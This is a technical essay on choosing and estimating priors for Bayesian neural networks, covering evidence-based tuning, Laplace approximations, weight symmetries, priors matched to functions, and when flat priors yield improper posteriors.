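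The results were mostly favourable. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet reached 86.1% accuracy, against 83.7% with hyperparameters from earlier work, and a simpler convolutional network reached 80.5%, against 77.4%. On six of eight small regression problems, the method, using only the posterior mode, matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian predictions. It did worst on the smallest dataset, on the resistance of yacht hulls, where its loss with the full Gauss–Newton matrix was 5.89, against 1.01 for the best cross-validated method. Ranking about 40 architectures by evidence gave a rank correlation with test accuracy of 97% on the CIFAR images and 69% on pictures of clothing.

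The approach is now in routine use. *laplax* (2025) provides software for it, and *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) uses MacKay's evidence in an outer loop to set the penalties of networks that imitate physical formulas. Many users train the network in the ordinary way and apply the Laplace approximation only afterwards, a simpler method that *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth $\tau$* (2025) calls post-hoc Laplace. It takes less computation than adjusting the prior during training and works for networks that others have trained.

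Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, avoid the curvature matrix altogether. They approximate the posterior by a Gaussian $q(w)$ with the same variance $s^2$ for every weight, and maximise a lower bound on the log evidence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \alpha)\big].$$

This bound fails badly when weights far outnumber observations, and a linear model shows why. The terms that involve $s^2$ are $-\frac12 s^2\sum\lambda_k - \frac12 K\alpha s^2 + \frac12 K\log s^2$, which are largest when

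$$s^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha + \frac1K\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

At most $n$ of the $\lambda$'s are nonzero, so their average over a million weights can be tiny. The best $s^2$ is then almost the prior variance $1/\alpha$, even in the few directions that the data determine sharply. As a result, the network hardly fits the data. Harvey and colleagues multiply the likelihood term by $K/n$, which turns the average into $\frac1n\sum\lambda_k$. This raised accuracy from 28.6% to 87.3% for a network of over a million weights with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a set of image and text problems, the method took under 3 hours and was about as accurate as a search that took more than 88 hours.

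This method is useful, but it weakens the Bayesian argument for estimating $\alpha$. Multiplying the log-likelihood by $K/n$ is equivalent to observing every data point $K/n$ times, which is more than a thousand times in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The resulting objective is no longer a bound on the evidence for the data actually observed, and in Harvey and colleagues' regression example the method understates the uncertainty far from the data.

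### Rescaled networks with the same function

Post-hoc use has exposed another artefact, similar to the one MacKay found in the robot arm. Most modern networks use ReLU hidden units, which output $\max(0, z)$ instead of the logistic curve. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number $r$ multiplies its output by $r$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $r$ cancels the change, so the network computes the same function with different weights. Pal and Rai (2026) showed in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling nevertheless changes the estimated $\alpha$.

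Their simplest example has one input, one hidden unit and two weights, $f(x) = c\max(0, ax)$, with $a$, $c$ and all the inputs positive. On the data this is just the line $acx$. Rescaling turns the weights into $ra$ and $c/r$, so the sum of squared weights is

$$Q = r^2a^2 + \frac{c^2}{r^2}.$$

Let $\kappa = \sum x_i^2/\sigma^2$, which measures the amount of information in the data. The curvature matrix has eigenvalues $\kappa Q$ and 0, since the data determine the product of the two weights and nothing else. MacKay's update then becomes

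$$\alpha Q = g = \frac{\kappa Q}{\kappa Q + \alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha^2 + \kappa Q\,\alpha - \kappa = 0,$$

whose positive solution is

$$\alpha = \frac{-\kappa Q + \sqrt{\kappa^2Q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}.$$

With $a = c = \kappa = 1$ and no rescaling, $Q = 2$ and $\alpha = (-2 + \sqrt 8)/2 = 0.41$. With $r = 3$, the weights are 3 and $\frac13$, $Q$ is 9.11, and $\alpha$ falls to 0.11. The function is $f(x) = x$ in both cases, but the estimated variance of $f(x)$ rises from $0.83x^2$ to $0.99x^2$.

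Pal and Rai's remedy is to put every network into a standard form before estimating $\alpha$. Each hidden unit has a vector of incoming weights, including the intercept, of length $s$, and a vector of outgoing weights of length $t$. The method multiplies the incoming weights by $t^{\rho}s^{-(1-\rho)}$ and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor, where $\rho$ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0$ the incoming length becomes 1, with $\rho = 1$ the outgoing length becomes 1, and with $\rho = \frac12$ the two become equal. Adjusting one unit changes the lengths for connected units in other layers, so the program repeats the adjustments across the network until nothing changes. In the example with $r = 3$ and $\rho = \frac12$, the factor is $\frac13$, which returns both weights to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.41. In terms of the original weights, this is equivalent to giving each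 weight its own prior precision, which adjusts to compensate for any rescaling.

They tested this on a network trained to classify pictures of clothing, using 20 rescaled copies with identical outputs. The ordinary method gave values of $\alpha$ that differed by a factor of up to 4.1, and predicted probabilities that differed by up to 0.26. After standardisation, the differences were about one in a million. Rescaling could also change which of two networks of different widths had the higher evidence, although neither network's predictions had changed.

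These rescalings were far more severe than anything ordinary training produced. Retraining the clothing network from scratch changed $\log\alpha$ by only 0.016 (one standard deviation), against 0.36 for the random rescalings. Weight decay pulls each unit towards equal incoming and outgoing lengths, because that minimises the sum of squares. In the two-weight example, the balanced version is the true posterior mode, unlike the version with $r = 3$. The artefact therefore matters mainly when someone applies the Laplace approximation to a network that was not trained to a mode under the same prior, as is common in post-hoc use.

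But it can matter for networks as trained. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary method gave an average confidence of 53% when the accuracy was 77%. Standardising beforehand raised the confidence to 64% and left the accuracy unchanged. Three ResNets on CIFAR-100 gained nothing, because their last layers were already close to the standard form. Normalisation layers break the symmetry, so networks that have them can be standardised only in parts, such as the last layer. Standardising also adds a hyperparameter, $\rho$, which Pal and Rai choose by maximising the evidence. Its best value differed between networks.

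### When the Gaussian approximation fails

This method relies on the posterior being close to a Gaussian around the mode. For a model that is linear in its weights, the posterior is exactly Gaussian with any number of observations. A neural network is close to linear only for small changes in its weights, so the approximation is accurate only if the posterior is narrow, which requires many observations per weight. With few observations per weight, the Gaussian extends into regions where the network behaves quite differently than at the mode. MacKay's robot arm problem was a favourable case, with 400 measured coordinates for the 62 weights of a network with 12 hidden units.

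In the two-weight ReLU network, for example, the data do not constrain the weights along the direction in which $a$ rises and $c$ falls by the same amount, so the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation in that direction, $1/\sqrt{0.41} = 1.55$. Moving one standard deviation along it changes the weights from $(1, 1)$ to about $(2.1, -0.1)$ and the slope of the fitted line from 1 to −0.2. Weights drawn from the approximate posterior therefore give very poor predictions, even though the mode fits well. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known problem of the Laplace approximation.

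The usual fix is to predict with the network's linear approximation at the mode. The slope $ac$ then changes by the sum of the changes in $a$ and $c$, which is zero along this direction, so the bad predictions disappear. This makes the predictions consistent with the Gaussian, but the Gaussian describes the real posterior no better than before. More data would not help in this example either, because no amount of data can separate $a$ from $c$.

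The estimate of $\alpha$ can be useful even when the evidence is too unreliable to rank networks. In the 1993 competition, MacKay's updates for the 28 constants worked well, and his entry won by a significant margin. But he found computing the evidence "problematic", so he ranked his networks by their error on held-out data.

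## Whether the weights mean anything a prior could describe

All three approaches need a distribution over the weights, whether the user fixes its scale, averages over the scale or estimates it. Lee argues that nobody can hold beliefs about such weights, but starts from a network in which each weight has a clear meaning.

### From one hidden unit to two

With one input, one hidden unit and the weights $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$, $\gamma_0 = -6$ and $\gamma_1 = 10$, the fitted curve is

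$$\hat y = 1 + \frac{2}{1 + \exp(6 - 10x)}.$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the level on the left, where the logistic function is close to zero. The output weight $\beta_1$ is the range of the curve, which rises from 1 to 3. The centre of the rise is at $-\gamma_0/\gamma_1 = 0.6$. The slope weight $\gamma_1$ sets the steepness, and with $\gamma_1 = 10$ the middle 80% of the rise occurs between $x = 0.38$ and $x = 0.82$. An expert could have an opinion about all of these. A pharmacologist, for instance, may know roughly the dose at which a response sets in and how large it gets.

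The same interpretation works for a larger network if the units are far enough apart that at most one of them is changing at any given $x$. Two units with nearby centres and opposite slopes make a peak, which is still easy to picture. In real problems, however, the units typically overlap, and then this interpretation fails.

Lee shows this with measurements of the acceleration of a motorcyclist's head in the milliseconds after a crash. A least-squares fit with only two hidden units captures the main features of the data. But the fitted curve has more points of inflection than the network has hidden units, so no feature of the curve can be attributed to a particular unit. The two units have very similar centres and slopes, and each is about a hundred times as large as the data, but they nearly cancel and the fit is the small remainder.

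### Whether shrinkage excludes the good fit

Lee's claim that even a little shrinkage would usually rule out such a fit can be checked on a simpler curve of the same kind. Take two units centred at zero with slopes that differ by a small amount $\delta$, and with output weights $B$ and $-B$:

$$f(x) = B\Big[\Psi\big((1+\tfrac{\delta}{2})x\big) - \Psi\big((1-\tfrac{\delta}{2})x\big)\Big] \approx B\delta\, x\,\Psi'(x).$$

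The curve depends almost entirely on the product $B\delta$, so making the output weights ten times smaller and the difference in slopes ten times larger should change it little, as long as $\delta$ stays moderate. The table compares two such networks with a network of three ordinary, well-spread units.

| Output weights | Slopes | Centres | Weight-decay penalty at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
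| 100, −100 | 1.0223, 0.9777 | 0, 0 | 10,001 |
| 10, −10 | 1.223, 0.777 | 0, 0 | 101 |
| −2.5, 5, −2.5 | 1, 1.3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 25 |

All three curves fall to about −1, rise to about 1 and return to 0. The second and third stay within 0.05 of the first everywhere.

So Lee is right that shrinkage excludes the least-squares weights, but it need not exclude the curve. Weights a tenth of the size give nearly the same fit with two units, and adding a third unit lowers the penalty further. The motorcycle curve also falls, rises above its starting level and returns, so three units with weights of ordinary size should be able to fit it too. The drawback of shrinkage here is the extra hidden unit, which mattered more for computing in 2003 than it does now.

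The example still supports Lee's main point. An output weight of 100 and one of 10 describe the same feature of the same curve, so neither number means much by itself. Lee cites another example from Robinson's thesis, in which two fitted networks, each with three hidden units, give very similar curves from completely different weights.

### Looking at the functions instead

The usual reply is that people can judge a prior by the functions it implies, even if they have no opinion about single weights. Neal's check of plotting random functions works as follows:

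1. Choose a standard deviation for each group of weights, as in Neal's independent Gaussian priors.
2. Draw a value for every weight.
3. Compute the network's output over a grid of inputs, and plot it.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, perhaps twenty times.
5. If the curves look unreasonable for the problem, change the standard deviations and start again.

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, show that a common default, a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, can work badly. They drew functions from this prior for networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and as the depth increased, the functions turned into horizontal lines. They then drew weights for LeNet5, a small image classifier, and applied each draw to the MNIST handwritten digits. Averaged over 200 draws, the predictions were fairly even across the ten digits, but each draw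 assigned nearly all the images to one digit. The prior therefore amounted to a belief that almost every image shows the same digit, without specifying which one. A hierarchical prior with fixed constants had the same fault.

Lee's flat prior cannot pass this check, because an improper distribution cannot be sampled. His bounds on the weights make sampling possible. With one input and $\gamma_1$ uniform between −100,000 and 100,000, only one unit in 10,000 is at least as gentle as the curve in his own example, where $\gamma_1 = 10$. The rest are steeper, and nearly all of them are practically vertical steps. Their heights are in the tens of thousands, since he bounds the output weights at the same value. Nobody believes in such functions, but Lee could answer that his prior is not meant to describe a belief and that the data will correct it. The data easily correct the heights, but they correct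 the steepness only if some observations fall within the rise.

Lee does consider the functional view. He calls Neal's Gaussian process limit an elegant way to understand a prior, but points out that many users choose so few hidden units that the limit does not apply. This is a weak defence, because one can plot functions drawn from the prior for a network of any size.

### Tuning the weights to a chosen distribution over functions

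Tran and colleagues go further and choose the distribution over functions first. Their target is a Gaussian process whose covariance function has two easily interpreted constants. The amplitude is the typical height of the functions, and the lengthscale is the distance over which they vary. They then adjust the prior on the weights until the network's random functions resemble the target's.

This requires a measure of the difference between two distributions over functions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be written as

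$$W = \max_{\phi}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\phi(f)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}\big[\phi(f)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\phi$ assigns a score to each function and cannot change faster than the function itself does. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a set of inputs at which to compare the functions. For the regression problems they used 100 inputs, 70 of them from the training data and 30 at random.
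2. Draw 128 functions from the target and 128 from the network's prior, and evaluate them all at these inputs.
3. Train a second network to act as $\phi$, so that its average scores for the two sets differ as much as possible. The difference estimates the distance.
4. Change the constants of the weight prior slightly, in the direction that reduces the distance.

An earlier method minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which requires estimating the entropy of the network's functions. Tran and colleagues found that this improved the match for a few iterations and then made it worse. Their own procedure, which finishes before the posterior is computed, uses no training labels, so it is not a form of empirical Bayes.

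On CIFAR-10 they compared priors with standard constants against the same priors after tuning. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Gaussian, standard | Gaussian, tuned | Hierarchical, standard | Hierarchical, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| PreResNet20 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| VGG16 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

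Tuning helped in every case, but on all three networks the standard hierarchical prior did at least as well as the tuned Gaussian. The tuned priors gave the best results on most of the small regression datasets. Tran and colleagues admit that choosing a Gaussian process as the target is essentially heuristic, since no theory establishes that it is the right prior. For most experiments they put hyperpriors on its amplitude and lengthscale, which brings back the layers of constants that Lee complained about, though these ones are easier to think about.

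Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, argue that tuning the weight prior is not enough, so they also tune the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. With a wide hidden layer, the network's functions are roughly Gaussian at any set of inputs, so the Wasserstein distance can be computed from a formula, without a second network. On a standard target with 1 and with 16 inputs, tuning both gave a much closer match than tuning the weight prior alone. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025), their shorter paper, reports that a single wide layer with Gaussian weights can match or beat Tran and colleagues' deeper networks.

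Sendera and colleagues point out that different combinations of activation function and weight prior can produce the same distribution over functions, which is another reason to doubt that a weight has a meaning of its own. For example, doubling the height of the activation function has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation of the output weights. A statement such as "this weight is probably between −2 and 2" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the activation function.

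When a weight prior is tuned to match a distribution over functions, the match holds only near the inputs used for tuning. Far from them, the network may be too confident or too uncertain. Sendera and colleagues address this with periodic activation functions, which make the prior behave the same way everywhere. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) tunes a weight prior to a Gaussian process for networks that infer the parameters of a simulator. It spreads the tuning inputs uniformly over the possible range so that the method works with little data. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) instead trains a network to reproduce random functions from a reference process, partly because it remains unclear which functions a prior on the weights induces.

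### Many weight vectors for one function

Robinson's two networks gave similar curves. Exact symmetries, which change the weights but not the function, also give every network many equivalent copies.

The first symmetry is permutation of the hidden units, which gives a network with $H$ units $H!$ equivalent orderings. If the prior treats all units alike, so does the posterior. The weight from the third input to the eleventh hidden unit then has the same posterior as the weight from that input to any other hidden unit, so we can't hold a belief about the eleventh unit in particular. Some researchers remove this symmetry by sorting the units by their intercepts. This defines which unit is the eleventh, but its position indicates little about what the unit does.

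A second symmetry reverses signs. For a logistic unit $\Psi(-z) = 1 - \Psi(z)$, so changing the signs of both $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ leaves the network's output the same if the old $\beta_j$ is added to the intercept $\beta_0$. Even Lee's one-unit curve can be written a second way, with $\beta_0 = 3$, $\beta_1 = -2$, $\gamma_0 = 6$ and $\gamma_1 = -10$, where $\beta_0$ is the level on the right instead of the left. The meaning of $\beta_0$ in the original example therefore depended on the convention that $\gamma_1$ is positive. Permutations and sign changes together give a network with 20 hidden units about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ equivalent weight vectors.

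ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry, the rescaling of incoming against outgoing weights that disturbed the estimate of $\alpha$ in the last section. The size of either set is therefore arbitrary, and only their product affects the output.

### A prior that respects rescaling

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, ask what these symmetries imply for the choice of prior. If only the function matters, a prior should in principle give equal density to weights that a symmetry connects. For rescaling, their example of a matching prior on an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $w'$ is

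$$p(w, w') \propto \frac{1}{w\,w'}.$$

Replacing $w$ by $cw$ and $w'$ by $w'/c$ leaves the product unchanged, so the density is also unchanged. This prior is improper, like Lee's, but it is flat in the logarithms of the weights rather than in the weights.

A flat prior is invariant to rescaling only if a unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. In a network with 10 inputs and one output, a hidden unit has 11 incoming weights, including the intercept, and 1 outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one multiplies the volume of a region of weight space by $2^{11}/2 = 1{,}024$, so the flat prior gives the rescaled region 1,024 times as much mass, although it contains the same functions. This problem doesn't arise for Lee, whose logistic units lack the rescaling symmetry, but it means that invariance to rescaling can't be an argument for using his prior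 in a ReLU network.

Kobialka and colleagues do not recommend the improper prior either. They describe it as atypical and advocate the ordinary Gaussian with one variance for all weights. This Gaussian keeps the permutation symmetry but breaks the rescaling symmetry, since it favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. They do see one use for a flat prior, on the hidden intercepts, because the two lengths are exactly equal at the posterior mode only if the intercepts have no penalty. In their experiments, a flat prior widened the intercepts' posteriors but left their shape near the mode much the same.

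### Weights that look as if they had learned nothing

Their main result concerns networks with more hidden units than the problem needs. They begin with a network that can only represent a straight line through the origin,

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1m}\,w_{2m}\,x,$$

which has $2M$ weights for a single slope. Suppose the data determine the slope exactly, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. In the posterior each weight still has mean zero, and its variance differs from $\tau^2$ only by a term that shrinks as $1/M^2$. The covariance between a unit's two weights is the slope divided by $M$. With a slope of 1, $\tau = 1$ and 100 units, this gives a correlation of about 0.01 within each unit. Nobody could detect the slope from any one weight, but the 100 small covariances add up to exactly 1.

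Similarly, a ReLU network with spare units can replace one unit by $k$ copies, where copy $m$ has all its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$ and the shares $\rho_m$ add up to 1. Each copy contributes $\sqrt{\rho_m} \cdot \sqrt{\rho_m} = \rho_m$ of the original output, so the function is the same. The sum of squared weights is also the same, so the Gaussian prior gives every split the same density. Kobialka and colleagues show that, close to the set of such solutions, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameter $(p+1)/2$ for a network with $p$ inputs and no intercepts. The data do not affect this distribution. With 10 inputs and two copies, the first copy's share has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.14. As the number of copies increases, the average weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the covariance between the weights of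 different copies as $1/k^2$.

For deeper networks they use a more general argument. Where a change in the weights has no effect on the outputs at the training points, the likelihood is flat, and the posterior in that direction is just the prior. They call the result prior conformity. In the Gaussian approximation of the last section, its extent follows from the effective number of parameters. Averaged over all the directions, or equally over all the weights,

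$$\frac{\text{posterior variance}}{\text{prior variance}} = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_k + \alpha} = 1 - \frac{g}{K}.$$

If the data determine 100 directions in a network with 10,000 weights, the variance of a typical weight falls by only 1%.

Another of their theorems covers whole layers. In a ReLU network without intercepts, let $d_l$ be the number of weights in layer $l$, $\tau_l^2$ their prior variance and $\|W_l\|^2$ the sum of their squares. Then the posterior expectation

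$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_l\|^2}{\tau_l^2} - d_l$$

is the same for every layer. Under the prior it is zero, so this quantity measures how much the data have enlarged the weights, and the enlargement is equal in all layers. A layer with many weights spreads it thinly, and its individual weights look even more like the prior.

### How well this holds in sampled networks

The results about copied units assume that much of the posterior's mass lies near the set of smallest solutions, and the theory mainly covers fully connected ReLU networks. Kobialka and colleagues therefore also sampled real posteriors, using far more computation than earlier studies. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 separate chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units, trained on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings.

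The posteriors of weights between hidden layers closely matched their Gaussian priors. Those of weights in the first and last layers did not, and often had several peaks or were much narrower than the prior. Kobialka and colleagues attribute this partly to the intercepts, which disturb the rescaling symmetry most near the network's inputs and outputs. A convolutional network for images of clothing showed similar effects. In a small network without spare units, the posteriors instead split into distinct patterns that reflected the symmetries.

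The data did affect the sampled networks, even though a weight whose posterior resembles its prior seems to have learned nothing. Their weights had an intricate pattern of correlations, which plots of one weight at a time don't show. The networks also predicted well. On the aircraft noise data, a sampled network with three hidden layers had an error of 0.184, against 0.269 for an ensemble of ten networks trained in the ordinary way. Sampling had a lower error on two of three other datasets and a slightly higher error on the third. Researchers have reported, however, that the data have no effect on certain approximations to the posterior in wide networks.

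This limits what anyone can infer from a single weight. Its posterior may be centred on zero even if the connection is important, or as wide as the prior even if the network has learned something. Arnstad and colleagues likewise say that heavy overparameterisation obscures how the distribution of the weights relates to the data. Quantities that describe a group of weights, such as the total size of a layer's weights or the scale of all the weights leaving one input, are more informative. This gives some support to automatic relevance determination, which uses such scales in the first layer, where the posterior does depart from the prior.

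Lee's premise therefore holds up better than his conclusion. Individual weights have no meaning that a prior could describe, and modern networks have made this more obvious. But a Gaussian prior on thousands of weights need not express a belief about any of them. It affects the function through a few scales, which a user can estimate or check by plotting draws. Prior conformity also makes the choice of prior matter more as a network grows, because the data leave more directions undetermined. A Gaussian prior keeps the weights within a few standard deviations of zero in those directions, whereas a flat prior does not confine them.

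## When an improper prior gives no valid posterior

A flat prior has infinite mass in the directions of weight space that the data leave undetermined. Whether this does any harm depends on the integral

$$m(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,\pi(w)\,dw,$$

by which Bayes' rule divides the likelihood times the prior. If $m(D)$ is finite, the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution, even though the prior was not. If it is infinite, nothing can rescale the product into a distribution, and there are no posterior means, intervals or predictions to compute. A prior that is proper for every parameter avoids this for practically all datasets, because $m(D)$ is then itself a probability density over datasets.

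*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) gives a minimal example of the failure. A single observation $y$ has distribution $N(\theta_1 + \theta_2, 1)$, and both parameters have flat priors. The data determine the sum of the parameters but not their difference, so the posterior density is a ridge of constant height and infinite length. But the distribution of each parameter given the other is a proper Gaussian, for example $N(y - \theta_2, 1)$ for $\theta_1$. A Gibbs sampler draws each parameter in turn given the rest, so it runs without an error. The two parameters wander in opposite directions, each by about 140 after 10,000 rounds, while their sum stays close to $y$.

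To find the failures in a network, integrate out the parameters that have standard distributions. Under Lee's prior with fixed hidden-layer weights $\gamma$, the squared error is $S = R + (\beta - \hat\beta)'Z'Z(\beta - \hat\beta)$, where $R$ is the residual sum of squares of the least-squares fit. The integral over the output weights $\beta$ gives $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{(H+1)/2}|Z'Z|^{-1/2}$. The integral over $\sigma^2$ then leaves

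$$p(\gamma \mid D) \propto \pi(\gamma)\;|Z'Z|^{-1/2}\;R^{-(n-H-1)/2},$$

provided that $n > H+1$ and $R > 0$. This has an infinite integral if it fails to fall fast enough as the weights grow, or if it rises too sharply where $|Z'Z|$ or $R$ approaches zero.

### Steep units

Suppose a network with one input has a single hidden unit, centred in the gap between two neighbouring data points. As the unit gets steeper, its outputs at the data points tend to 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The likelihood tends to the likelihood of a step function, which is a positive constant. In most statistical models the likelihood falls to zero as the parameters grow, but Lee points out that here it does not.

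In terms of centre and steepness $s$, the flat prior has density $|s|$, so the prior mass of units centred in this gap with steepness between 0 and $D$ is the width of the gap times $D^2/2$. This mass grows without limit as $D$ increases, and so does the posterior mass. With $p$ inputs, the mass grows in proportion to $D^{p+1}$.

These steps can fit the data as well as any single S-curve. For the four data points used throughout ($y = 0, 3, 1, 4$), a step at $x = 1.5$ has a squared error of 4.7, and no single S-curve has a lower one.

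### Collinear units

If two hidden units have the same outputs at every data point, only the sum of their output weights affects the fit. This is the $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ problem again, and $|Z'Z|^{-1/2}$ is infinite. However, two units coincide exactly only on a set of hidden-layer weights with zero volume, so whether the integral is finite depends on how quickly the factor grows near that set. It grows as one over the distance between the two units' weight vectors. These vectors have at least two entries, and one over the distance has a finite integral around a point in two or more dimensions. Merging two moderate units therefore does not make the posterior improper.

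The problem is worse when a unit is nearly flat. With one input, as $\gamma_1 \to 0$ the unit's output becomes a straight line with slope proportional to $\beta_1\gamma_1$. Halving $\gamma_1$ and doubling $\beta_1$ gives practically the same line, so as $\gamma_1$ shrinks, the range of $\beta_1$ that produces a given range of slopes grows proportionally. The factor $|Z'Z|^{-1/2}$ then behaves like $1/|\gamma_1|$, whose integral around zero is infinite. With two or more inputs, the unit becomes flat only when all the slopes go to zero together, and the integral around that point is finite.

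The same problem affects the hybrid prior, which is flat in the output weights and Gaussian in the hidden-layer weights. Lee states that its posterior is proper. But a Gaussian density is positive at $\gamma_1 = 0$, so with one input the integral diverges there. His comparison of priors, which uses data on ozone levels, has only one input. Any bound on $|Z'Z|$ or on the output weights removes the problem.

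The Gaussian tails are also essential. As a unit's intercept goes to $-\infty$, its outputs shrink like $e^{\gamma_0}$ and $|Z'Z|^{-1/2}$ grows like $e^{|\gamma_0|}$. A Gaussian density decays fast enough to offset this growth, but a Student-t density does not. An inverse-gamma hyperprior on the variance of the hidden-layer weights gives them Student-t tails, so it makes the posterior improper for any number of inputs if the prior on the output weights remains flat and unbounded.

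### A perfect fit

The noise variance can cause the same failure even when every weight has a proper prior. Take one observation $y = 2$ of an unknown mean $\mu \sim N(0,1)$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the usual prior $1/\sigma^2$. After averaging over $\mu$,

$$y \mid \sigma^2 \sim N(0,\ 1+\sigma^2).$$

As $\sigma^2 \to 0$, the density at $y = 2$ tends to 0.054, which is simply the prior density of $\mu$ at 2. Near zero the integral over the noise variance is therefore about

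$$0.054 \int_0 \frac{d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = \infty.$$

With only one observation, the mean can fit the data exactly, so the data do not rule out zero noise, and the prior has infinite mass near it. A second observation with a different value solves the problem because no single mean can fit both. The likelihood then contains the factor $\exp\{-(y_1 - y_2)^2/4\sigma^2\}$, which vanishes much faster than $1/\sigma^2$ grows as $\sigma \to 0$.

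As the noise variance $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, a network's likelihood averaged over the weights tends to the prior density of functions that pass exactly through the data. If the network can interpolate the data, this density is generally positive, and the integral over $\sigma^2$ diverges under the prior $1/\sigma^2$. The original four-point network, with three fixed steps and $\alpha = 1$, had a proper posterior only because its noise variance was fixed at 1. Under the prior $1/\sigma^2$ its posterior is improper, because the average likelihood at zero noise is still positive, at about a thousandth of its peak. Even if the range of $\sigma^2$ stops at $10^{-308}$, roughly the smallest number in ordinary computer arithmetic, about a fifth of the posterior mass belongs to networks with practically no noise.

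The divergence comes from averaging over $\sigma^2$ with a prior that has infinite mass near zero, not from the exact fit itself. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) takes the noise to zero and studies the posterior over models that reproduce the data exactly. In that limit the normalising constant is the evidence, which can be used to compare models.

Dixit and Roy (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, give a matching condition for the relevance vector machine, a regression model with one basis function per observation. They give the noise precision $1/\sigma^2$ a prior proportional to $(1/\sigma^2)^{c-1}e^{-d/\sigma^2}$. If the priors on the weights' precisions are proper, the posterior is proper whenever $c > -n/2$ and

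$$R + 2d > 0.$$

With as many basis functions as observations, $R$ is usually zero, so $d$ has to be positive, which means using an inverse-gamma prior with a positive scale on the noise variance. A prior that is flat in $\sigma$ instead of $\log\sigma$ also works, because it has finite mass near zero.

### Classes that the network separates

A perfect fit can also make the posterior improper in classification, even though there is no noise variance. Suppose a model with one weight assigns probability $\Psi(wx)$ to class 1, and the data are one case of class 1 at $x = 1$ and one of class 0 at $x = -1$. The likelihood is $\Psi(w)^2$, which rises towards 1 as $w$ grows, so its integral under a flat prior is infinite. If both cases are at $x = 1$, the classes overlap and the likelihood becomes $\Psi(w)(1-\Psi(w))$, whose integral is 1, so the posterior is proper.

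*On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) discusses this problem, called separation, for logistic regression. It is more common in neural networks because a network with enough hidden units can separate any data in which no two identical inputs have different labels, whereas logistic regression can separate only classes that lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Once a network separates the data, multiplying its output weights by ten only makes its correct predictions more confident.

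A Cauchy prior makes the posterior proper because the prior density falls as $1/w^2$ for large $w$. But in the separated example the posterior mean of $w$ is still infinite, since the integral of $w \cdot 1/w^2$ diverges. Predicted probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their posterior means are finite.

With a softmax output, flat priors on all the output intercepts also give an improper posterior, however much the classes overlap, because adding the same constant to every class's output does not change the probabilities. Fixing one class's output at zero prevents this.

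### Do Lee's bounds work?

Lee requires $|Z'Z| > C$ and every hidden-layer weight to be below $D$ in absolute value, with $C = 0.0001$ and $D = 100{,}000$. The first condition excludes collinear units, including steep units that lie outside the range of the data or share a gap between data points. The second cuts off the infinite tail. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) write in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* that truncating a flat prior is typically enough to give a valid posterior.

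Lee's printed proof does not establish this. After integrating out the output weights, it replaces the factor $e^{-R/2\sigma^2}$ by its upper bound of 1. This leaves a negative power of $\sigma$, whose integral diverges at zero, but the proof gives it a finite value. The proof also has $|Z'Z|$ to the power $+\frac12$ instead of $-\frac12$. With the printed exponent, the last integral would be finite even without the bound $C$.

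Keeping the exponential repairs most of the argument. Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest residual sum of squares that the network can reach within the bounds. Then

$$\int |Z'Z|^{-1/2}\,R^{-(n-H-1)/2}\,d\gamma \;\le\; C^{-1/2}\,R_{\min}^{-(n-H-1)/2}\,(2D)^{H(p+1)},$$

which is finite if $R_{\min} > 0$. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, that no network within the bounds fits the data perfectly.

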